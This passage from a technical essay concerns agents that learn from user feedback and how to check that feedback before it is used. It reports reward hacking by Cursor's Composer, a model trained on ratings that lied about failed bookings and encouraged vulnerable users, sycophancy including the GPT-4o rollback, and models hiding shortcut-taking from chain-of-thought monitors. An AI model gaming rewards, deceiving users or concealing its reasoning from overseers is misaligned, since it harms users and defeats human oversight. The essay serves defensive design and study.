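Now consider a candidate change that halves the wrongful refusals and doubles the wrongful payments. The true number of mistakes rises from 100 to 125, but the visible number falls from 31 to 17. If $R$ is the number of wrongful refusals, $P$ the number of wrongful payments, and $v_R$ and $v_P$ the shares of each that come to light, the visible total is

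$$V = v_R R + v_P P.$$

With $v_R = 0.6$ and $v_P = 0.02$, the agent could make up to 30 extra wrongful payments for each wrongful refusal it avoided, and its feedback would look no worse. Collecting more feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong total. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated this imbalance in credit screening, with analysts reviewing every alarm but only 5% of the cases the system cleared. Learning from the visible errors often made the system miss cases it should have flagged. Auditing cases that raised no alarm can correct for this.

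Sometimes the agent's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly it can affect repeated retraining. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the model can predict repayment for one group only by predicting default for the other. Once it favours the smaller group, a tenth of the population, the lender observes only that group's repayments. Retraining on them makes the model's predictions as confident as its settings allow, and it goes on rejecting the other nine tenths. The example is deliberately extreme, and a real lender would have other evidence. But the refund agent has a mild version of the problem if nobody investigates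 the claims it refuses.

Errors also stay hidden when feedback about them arrives late. A customer can rate a refund within minutes, but a dispute filed with the bank may take weeks to reach the shop. An agent that updates every day will have learned from the rating many times before the dispute arrives.

### How Cursor's agent influenced its own score

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. The company deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) from its sessions with users, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that each round of training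 uses data from the model it is changing, or nearly so. Older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Cursor reports that, in a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two gains are small, and both are in user responses, which the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent assessment would be.

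The rewards also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. An earlier Cursor system shows the underlying arithmetic. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training of Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

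$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. For Tab, this was intended. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which leaves the number of accepted suggestions about the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Programmers lost little and had fewer interruptions.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its coding agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Jackson and colleagues say it did this deliberately, but ordinary trial and error could produce the same result. Training made valid attempts that failed less likely but didn't penalize invalid calls, so the share of invalid calls could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data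 as negative examples.

The second shortcut was harder to recognise because it looked like good practice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Some of those questions were probably useful, since Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and Cursor says the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though it has not published the new formula.

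Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object. This argument is convincing for a broken tool call, which leaves the user with nothing, but less so for a hidden security flaw or an undeserved refund, where the person giving feedback sees no problem or even benefits.

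Meta runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Meta's signal favoured too few questions, whereas Cursor's reward produced too many, because neither measured whether a question was needed.

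### Training on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small safety-trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave it good ratings for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

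Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, the method described in the previous section, improved the safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Another model filtered out conversations it judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from lying about success, but the agent began to talk users out of booking instead. The agent's own judgement was no safeguard either, as its written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

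The study's reliance on simulated users is a weakness. Williams and colleagues used a small language model to play most of them and designed the settings to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what can happen when an agent is trained on exploitable ratings, but they don't measure how common such ratings are.

Later work explains why even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user when the facts call for something else. Under idealised training, the new model $\pi_\beta$ gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ with probability

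$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns 0.2 more reward than correcting the user. At $\beta = 5$, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, which raises the rate to 40%. At $\beta = 10$, it reaches 65%. The users' preference is the same in both cases, and only the pressure to satisfy it has grown.

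Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models, which predict human preferences, to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. In a deployed product, the person who wrote the prompt normally also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the bias toward agreement worse, because that person may share the mistake.

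The risk that feedback rewards flattery depends heavily on who rates what, and under which instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people preferred the more validating of two answers with how often they preferred the less validating one, in three large collections of human preferences. The more validating answer led by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and by 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for false or indefensible moral claims, the more validating answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 in the third collection.

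Training with an automated judge instead of people can also make an agent sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grading rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model whose rules played those values down. Memory can also increase sycophancy without any training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. So an agent that remembers its customers may become more agreeable even if nobody rates it.

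### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. GPT-4o did not change itself. OpenAI's staff trained and approved the update, and feedback from deployment misled them as well as the model.

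OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, four days after the rollback began, and did not measure how much each change contributed.

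Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it shared the training signal's bias toward answers people liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test and trial results, and it released the update.

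On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI made more specific commitments in its later account. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Testing for sycophancy closes the gap that caused this failure, but letting a qualitative objection stop a release is probably more valuable because it could also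 catch problems nobody has written a test for.

Meta had a related failure with the twelfth version of its chatbot model. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version better in 70.7% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. Nie and colleagues also found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or saying goodnight, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to score these pleasantries highly. Meta decided not to use the user signals as a direct reward and used them only to help select training examples. Meta's live test revealed the failure, as OpenAI's trial had not, because it measured engagement, which Meta wanted to increase. The test would not have revealed that a model was keeping people talking against their own interests.

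### Mistaken and hostile sources

Some feedback is wrong. A customer may give the refund agent one star because the courier was rude or the bank took a week to process the payment. Random mistakes like these mostly cancel out over enough ratings, but they make improvement hard to see. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies and used their labels to test a reward model that scored each reply individually. Training barely improved the model's accuracy against the labels of one randomly chosen annotator, but raised it by about four points on pairs where all three agreed.

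Mistakes that many records share don't cancel out. Suppose an agent handles claims for lost parcels, and the courier's system marks those parcels as delivered. Every customer who truthfully reports a lost parcel will look dishonest. A thousand such cases will make the agent more confident that it should refuse these claims, and its log will show that it checked the delivery status each time.

Other sources of feedback have a reason to mislead the agent. Customers who want undeserved refunds benefit if the agent learns that leniency earns good ratings, and a group of them can submit many ratings. They only need access to a channel the agent learns from, not to its software. If the shop pools what the agent learns across customers, their feedback also changes how the agent treats everyone else.

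Keeping lessons separate for each customer limits that spread but can make harmful behavior harder to detect. Williams and colleagues warn that users could, deliberately or not, train a model to behave harmfully only with people who match their profile. Employees who test the agent with ordinary requests would then see nothing wrong, because their requests would not fit that profile.

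## Checking feedback before the agent learns from it

A pleased customer may leave a five-star rating for a refund they weren't entitled to. To turn such ratings into validated feedback, the shop can record where each signal came from, limit what that source may influence, and look for a second signal that could contradict it. When early signals are misleading, the shop also has to wait for the real outcome. The checker should be allowed to give no verdict, and the shop should keep feedback that fails a check where the agent can't read it.

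### Recording the source and limiting its influence

The source record for a rating should include the customer's account, the order number, the time and the version of the agent that handled the request. It should also include whether the customer gained from the decision, because praise from someone who has just received €80 is weaker evidence of good service than praise from someone whose claim the agent turned down.

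This information often disappears when an agent condenses its memories. "A customer says the manager refunds all late parcels" can become "the manager refunds all late parcels", and the agent then treats a customer's claim as an instruction from the shop. Chen and colleagues describe a test for this problem, AuthMem-Bench, which keeps the claim and the available tool the same, varies whether the stored memory still shows how much authority its source had, and measures whether the agent carries out a prohibited action. Their survey also lists an attack, SkillJack, in which a harmful skill remains after the record it came from is deleted. Each summary or skill therefore needs a link to the feedback it came from.

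With sources on record, the shop can decide what each may influence. For the refund agent, the limits might look like this:

| Source | May influence | May not influence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating or message | How the agent words its replies | Who gets a refund |
| Courier's tracking record | Whether a parcel counts as late | Whether a customer counts as honest |
| Warehouse inspection of a returned item | Whether a past refund counts as correct | The refund policy |
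| Employee's correction | How the agent handles similar requests | Spending limits |

A lesson may also need limits on where the agent uses it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that repairs programs with recurring kinds of bug and keeps short written instructions for later repairs. One instruction passed tests on the kind of bug it came from. When the agent used it on every task, its average score was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never learned anything. The score was 0.816 when the agent used the instruction only on that kind of bug. In 27 further runs with the tasks in random order, the agent scored 0.063 higher with this limit than when it used the instruction on every task, and 0.055 higher than an agent that didn't learn.

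The instruction in that experiment was sound and based on accurate feedback. It did harm only because the agent applied it to bugs that the feedback didn't cover. A lesson from late deliveries of fresh flowers could also do harm if the refund agent applied it to late deliveries of furniture.

### Finding a second signal with different errors

A second signal helps only if it can be right when the first one is wrong. Suppose one check wrongly accepts a harmful lesson with probability $\beta_1$, and the shop adds another and requires both to pass. The chance that a harmful lesson gets through is

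$$\beta_{\text{both}} = \beta_1 \times \Pr(\text{check 2 accepts} \mid \text{check 1 wrongly accepts}).$$

Two checks that each let through 10% of harmful lessons together let through 1% if their errors are independent. They let through 6% if the second check accepts 60% of the harmful lessons that the first one missed. If both miss exactly the same lessons, the rate stays at 10%, and adding more checks that miss those same lessons doesn't lower it, as Cheng, Du and colleagues point out.

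By this standard, the shop has less evidence than it seems to, because a high rating, a thank-you message and a repeat purchase can all come from one customer's pleasure at getting money back. A warehouse inspection can show that the refund was unwarranted despite all three, since a vase that the customer reported as broken may come back intact.

Cheng, Du and colleagues built their acceptance test from four examples the agent could see, four private tests it could not see, and at least six checks of how a program's outputs relate to each other. These relationship checks don't require knowing the correct output. The shop could also write checks of this kind, such as that changing a customer's name doesn't change the decision, or that a parcel ten days late doesn't get worse treatment than one five days late.

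Across the 27 runs, the agent accepted 63 instructions, and the researchers observed no harmful acceptances. This is encouraging, although it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. In some comparisons, more permissive checks gave higher average performance than stricter ones, along with some immediate losses.

### Waiting for the real outcome

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenETA, an agent system for controlling robot arms. To finish a task, the agent passes several milestones, such as gripping an object and placing it. The system logs these milestones to help diagnose failures, but it counts an attempt as successful only if the simulator's final check passes, so a robot that grips a bowl and then drops it has failed.

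A high rating is a milestone that comes before the outcome the shop cares about. For a refund on a broken item, the shop may not learn that outcome until the warehouse opens the returned parcel two weeks later. Until then, the shop can store the rating without letting the agent learn from it.

Looking too early also makes recent decisions seem better than they are, because some of the bad news is still on its way. If the shop has found $B$ bad refunds after $d$ days, and a share $F(d)$ of bad refunds normally comes to light by then, the eventual number is about

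$$\frac{B}{F(d)}.$$

If the shop has found 30 bad refunds after one week, and 40% are normally known by then, it should expect about 75 in total. This works only while the usual delays hold. If a new kind of fraud takes longer to surface, the estimate will be too low.

Waiting slows learning, and it can also lead the agent to learn from the behaviour of an outdated model, which is partly why Cursor retrains its coding agent on a five-hour cycle. A reasonable compromise is to learn quickly from signals that are final as soon as they arrive, such as an error message from the payment system, and slowly from anything that affects who gets money.

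Even a confirmed success is weak evidence for the lesson an agent draws from it. Chen, Huai and colleagues extracted step-by-step guidance from successful robot runs and tested it on the same tasks with new starting conditions. The robot succeeded in one of 30 attempts with the guidance and four of 30 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think the guidance helped.

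### Abstention and quarantine

Some cases have no clear answer, so a checker needs to be able to answer "can't tell" as well as "correct" or "wrong". Without that option, a checker given a customer's blurred photo of a cracked vase will guess, and the agent will learn from the guess.

The shop should record these verdicts separately and never count them as successes. OpenETA treats a robot agent's requests for help this way. In a test of 400 runs without human assistance, 66 of the 344 failures ended with the agent asking for a person. The researchers counted all 66 as failures but labelled them, so readers can distinguish them from runs that ran out of time.

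Leaving unclear cases out of the data would repeat Cursor's mistake with invalid tool calls. If the refund agent keeps poor notes on doubtful refunds, the checker can't judge them, and the agent avoids a penalty. An employee should examine a random sample of the unclear cases, and the shop should investigate if their share rises.

Feedback that fails a check should be quarantined in a store that employees can read but the agent can't. Cheng, Du and colleagues log every rejected proposal but never show it to the agent or to the program that writes the next proposal. Keeping rejected feedback is useful, though deleting it would be simpler. Staff can spot patterns that a single suspicious rating wouldn't reveal, such as 40 from new accounts in the same week, which suggest a campaign. They can also rerun the checks on feedback that was rejected by mistake.

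Rejected changes can also show why an agent isn't improving. None of the changes that Chen, Huai and colleagues tested met all their requirements. They found that most only added another visual check or recovery rule, which took up the robot's time without fixing the original fault.

### Tests, human labels and AI judges

The checks above need an executable test, a human reviewer or an AI judge to decide whether a piece of feedback is right, and each of these has different weaknesses.

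| Evaluator | Cost | Coverage | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | A programmer's time to write, usually little to repeat | Only what somebody has turned into a rule | Accepts work that exploits a gap in the test |
| Human label | Minutes of staff time per case | Anything a person can judge from the case record | Reviewers disagree or overlook things |
| AI judge | Little per case | Every case, including tone and reasons | Flags many proper cases and may favour agreeable answers |

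Repeating tests can take a lot of time and compute. The 400 robot runs took 19.6 hours and about 228 million tokens, including the agent's own work. Gaps in a test can also do lasting damage if an agent trains on it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both learned to cheat reliably and kept cheating in environments with a different structure. A shop that rewards its agent for passing a weak test may therefore find the agent cheating in situations the test never covered.

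Human labels are very noisy, which is why Meta's reward model showed a clear gain only on cases where all three annotators agreed. Collecting several labels per case makes real improvement easier to see but multiplies the cost of labeling.

AI judges can read everything, but they raise many false alarms when the problem is rare. Google DeepMind researchers ran AI judges over a model's responses to 50,000 user prompts and warned that many of the cases the judges flagged were probably false positives. Suppose the shop's agent grants 8,000 refunds, 240 of them wrongly, and an AI judge catches 90% of the wrong refunds but also flags 5% of the proper ones. It flags 216 wrong refunds and 388 proper ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags are mistakes. If the agent learned directly from those flags, it would mostly learn to refuse refunds to honest customers.

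AI judges can also share a bias, such as the preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues found in reward models. Asking the same judge again doesn't remove that kind of error.

These results come from different tasks, so they don't give a general ranking. They do suggest that the shop can use tests for firm rules such as spending limits, an AI judge to pick out suspicious refunds, and employees to decide those cases. Employees also need to check some refunds that the judge did not flag, to learn what it misses.

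### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

None of this works if the agent can decide for itself whether it succeeded. In OpenETA, the agent can't issue a reward or read the simulator's hidden information. The software around the agent accepts a reward only if it comes from a trusted source and its identifiers match the current session and action, so the agent can't reuse a reward from an earlier success. In the shop, a refund should count as correct when the warehouse or order system confirms it under the right order number. The shop should check any note from the agent saying that the matter ended well.

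An agent can also come to influence the standard it is judged by. Chen and colleagues discuss a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator can change along with the agent. Even a complete log of the agent's updates might then not reveal a drift in its behaviour, because the criterion used to select those updates may have drifted too. The shop should record which version of the evaluator gave each verdict and keep one version fixed for comparison. The fixed version will need updating when the refund policy changes, but an employee should make that decision.

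Suppose an agent issues refunds and keeps its own record of them. If it left half of its wrongful refunds out of the record, its measured error rate would fall by about half with no improvement in its decisions. The payment system should therefore record the refunds, and the agent should not have permission to edit that record.

### Auditing cases that nobody complains about

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests, granting 8,000 and denying 2,000. Complaints reveal 100 wrong denials. An employee also checks a random 400 (5%) of the grants and finds 12 that the agent should have denied.

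A manager who compares 100 with 12 will think the agent is too strict and loosen the policy. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because the 12 come from only a twentieth of the grants. Each audited grant stands for $1/0.05 = 20$ grants, so the estimated number of wrong grants is $12 \times 20 = 240$. In general, if $S$ is the set of audited cases, $y_i$ is 1 when case $i$ was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that case $i$ had of entering the audit, the estimate is

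$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

With only 12 errors, the estimate is uncertain. The error rate in the sample is 3%, which gives a standard error of

$$8{,}000 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{400} \times 0.95} \approx 66,$$

where the factor 0.95 reflects that the employee has already checked 5% of the grants. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 240, or roughly 110 to 370. Even the lower end exceeds the 100 known wrong denials, so the corrected figures point towards tightening the policy.

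Complaints don't settle the matter, because some wrongly refused customers don't complain. If 60% of them do, there were about 167 wrong denials, which is fewer than the estimated 240 wrong grants but well inside the interval. If fewer than about 42% complain, wrong denials outnumber the estimated wrong grants. The shop should therefore audit denials before it changes the policy in either direction. There are fewer denials than grants, so checking 400 would mean a 20% sample, and each error found would stand for 5. The shop also has to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as refusing one honest customer.

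Weighting the audited cases also magnifies the employee's mistakes. If the employee wrongly marks 1% of proper grants as errors, about four of the 12 errors are false, and the correct estimate would be about 160, not 240. If the agent trains on the audited cases with these weights, one mislabelled grant counts as 20. A second employee should therefore check the 12 errors, which takes little time.

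At five minutes a case, an audit of 400 grants takes about 33 hours. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many cases. The shop can use some of that time better by checking every refund above €200, with a weight of 1, and 5% of the rest, with a weight of 20. But every refund needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for cases that could never be selected. The shop should also draw the sample after the agent has decided, so the agent can't behave differently in cases it expects an employee to check.

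### When a learning signal changes the reviewers' evidence

Reviewers can often learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. This depends on the model having no incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

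Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which a model did have such an incentive. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Yet signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

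If the 26% accurately reflects the change in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for hacking-related terms would have found far fewer and reported a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. A learning signal should therefore not act on the evidence that reviewers rely on.

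The result agrees with OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent.

The damage isn't always this visible. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss in how well reviewers could monitor them. This may be because the pressure was weaker. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly, whereas seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave.

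Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI but explains what OpenAI's evidence could miss. A model that mentioned a dangerous goal in only 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and received a lower score each time, could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing OpenAI's overall measure of monitorability. Even careful developers evidently expose reasoning to grading by mistake. The review notes that Anthropic had done so with three models, in 8% of training episodes.

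Penalising only a model's final answer may still change what it reveals in its reasoning. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting in its final answer to a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning.

The refund agent's notes have the same weakness. If the shop lowers the agent's score whenever it writes "refunded to get a good rating", the agent may learn to write a more acceptable reason for the same refund. Employees can use the notes to find suspicious cases, but the score should depend on whether the order and warehouse records support the refund. Even this arrangement could gradually change what the agent writes, so the random audit has to include refunds whose notes look fine.

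## Testing a proposed change before it is kept

Feedback can be accurate and still lead to a bad change. Suppose an employee confirms that the refund agent refused 30 honest customers because the courier's system had marked their lost parcels as delivered. The agent proposes ignoring the courier's delivery status from now on. This would fix all 30 cases, but the agent would also start refunding customers it now correctly refuses because their parcels did arrive.

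An average score can hide such trade-offs. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used four published methods to revise agents' harnesses automatically on banking-service and coding tasks. This produced 16 revised agents, each of which was run eight times per task. Every revised agent solved some tasks that the original had failed all eight times, and failed all eight times on some that the original had solved at least once. One banking agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10 in this way, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points. Some of this turnover is due to chance, because an agent with a one-in-eight chance of solving a task will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time.

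### The gate as a procedure

An admission gate compares the current version of the agent with the candidate on the same past cases. The procedure has six steps.

1. Freeze the candidate. The agent can no longer edit it, and has no access to the gate, its test cases or its records.
2. Select the cases. Some are the failures that prompted the change, and others are protected cases, which the current version handles correctly.
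3. Replay them under both versions, preferably several times, because a language model can answer the same request differently on each run.
4. Reject the candidate unless it improves on the failures by more than chance would explain.
5. Reject it if it breaks more than a set share of the protected cases, however large the improvement.
6. Record the candidate, its scores and the reason for the verdict before any change takes effect.

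The shop would run this in a copy of its order system, so that no money moves during a test.

A candidate can also pass by memorising the answers. For example, the instruction "refund order 48213" would fix one failed case but help with no others. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a check for this that runs before the performance test. A separate AI judge inspects every file the candidate edits, and rejects the candidate if a file leaks test data or adds too many worked examples to the prompt.

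### A gate for credit screening

Akhtyamov tests how well such a gate works by simulating credit screening in which people see nearly all false alarms but few missed cases. A lender's system handles 23,000 alerts, each linking a company's part-owner to an official list, a news report or a political office. The system should flag an alert if the link is of a kind that counts and the owner's stake is at least 25%, and clear it otherwise.

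The rule changes after 70% of the alerts. In some runs the ownership threshold rises, and in others certain kinds of link stop counting. In the rest, the system has to multiply stakes along a chain of companies, so someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of the borrower has an effective stake of 20%. In every run, the old version raises too many false alarms after the change. Each of the three kinds of change comes in three sizes, with ten runs per size, for a total of 90 runs.

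The simulation used no language models. The agent was a fixed rule with a 2% random error rate, and a program drew candidates at random from a list of possible edits that included the correct fix. The simulation therefore tested how well the gate selects changes, and it provides little evidence about how well an AI system would invent them.

The gate starts from the kind of error, $k$, that prompted the candidate, which is either false alarms or missed cases. It looks at the $n_k$ past cases in which that error is possible. For false alarms, these are the cases that the system should clear. Let $b$ be the number of them that the current version gets wrong and the candidate gets right, and let $c$ be the number for which the reverse is true. The estimated reduction in the error rate, $\hat{g}$, and its estimated variance are

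$$\hat{g} = \frac{b-c}{n_k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{var}} = \frac{b+c}{n_k^2} - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n_k^3}.$$

Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, which removes much of the noise that comes from some cases being harder than others. The gate admits the candidate only if

$$\hat{g} - 1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\text{var}}} > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{r}{|C|} \le \varepsilon.$$

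Here $C$ is the set of past cases that the current version decides correctly, $|C|$ is their number, and $r$ is how many of them the candidate gets wrong. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.005. The first condition requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction to lie above zero. The second allows the candidate to get at most 0.5% of the cases in $C$ wrong, or five out of 1,000. A tolerance of zero would block almost any change, because random errors alone change the outcome of some cases.

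In one run, the program proposed that an official listing should no longer count as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 past cases that the system should clear, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so

$$\hat{g} = \frac{287-4}{4{,}561} \approx 0.062.$$

That is a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9), which easily meets the first condition. But of the 6,696 cases the current version had decided correctly, the candidate got 864 (12.9%) wrong, nearly all by clearing owners it should have flagged. That share is about 26 times the tolerance, so the gate rejected the edit. Later in the same run, the gate admitted a candidate that calculated effective stakes. This candidate cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and got 21 (0.31%) of the previously correct cases wrong.

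Over all 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidate changes, and none increased errors on past cases held back from the gate. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler rule, which kept any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 alerts. That rule admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the final system missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

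The table gives the final rates of false alarms and missed cases for rule changes of medium size.

| Change to the rule | No adaptation | Adaptation without the gate | Adaptation with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Fewer kinds of link count | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
| Effective stakes | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |

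A manager who watched only the false alarms couldn't tell the last two columns apart. In the second row, the system without the gate reduced its false alarms by flagging almost no one. The simpler rule did well in the first row because raising the threshold happened to be the right fix.

Akhtyamov acknowledges that the count of zero harmful admissions is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate and the audit used alternate cases from one stream of past alerts, labeled by the same rule, so a change that passed the gate would almost always pass the audit too. The alerts that arrived after the adaptation period are a better test. On those, the system with the gate missed no more cases than one that had used the correct rule from the start.

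### Outdated labels and a tight tolerance

When a policy changes, the past cases are still labeled under the old policy. If the shop extends its return period from 14 to 30 days, its records still list the refusal of a return on day 20 as correct. A candidate that accepts such returns is right under the new policy, but the gate counts each acceptance as a regression. When Akhtyamov ran the gate with outdated labels, it rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one 470 times.

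The remedy is to relabel the past cases under the new policy. A program can do this from the stored facts, but a person has to write the policy as a rule first. The records can't supply the rule because they reflect only the old policy, and an agent that wrote it would be setting the standard for its own test. In the credit example, the compliance staff turn the regulator's new interpretation into code, and the system then searches for a harness that satisfies it. The gate will enforce any mistake in that code, but a short rule is much easier to check than thousands of labels.

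The tolerance caused a different problem. When the change to effective stakes was large, the system reached the correct fix in only five of ten runs, and the gate rejected that fix 24 times. Random errors caused these rejections. The old version sometimes gave the right answer only because a random error reversed its wrong decision. In the simulation, the same error reverses the new version's correct decision, so the gate counts a regression. Larger changes affect more of these cases. The published error rates imply that the correct fix would make about 0.54% of previously correct answers wrong in this way, just above the limit.

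With a tolerance of 1%, all ten runs recovered and the gate still accepted no harmful changes. Akhtyamov suggests scaling the tolerance to the noise expected in the cases a change affects. The simulation can't show how much harm a looser tolerance would allow, because no harmful change passed the gate at either setting.

### Rules written by language models

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) took its candidate changes from real language models. Agents built on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) worked on four sets of tasks: using everyday apps, command-line work, airline customer service, and retail customer service. Automated evaluators scored their sessions from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. When the scores stalled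 or fell and a further check confirmed a specific failure, the agent could write itself a rule in plain language.

The gate then replayed up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones with the new rule in force. The rule had to raise the score that had prompted it by at least 0.05 in one failed session. No score in any replayed session could fall by 0.05 or more.

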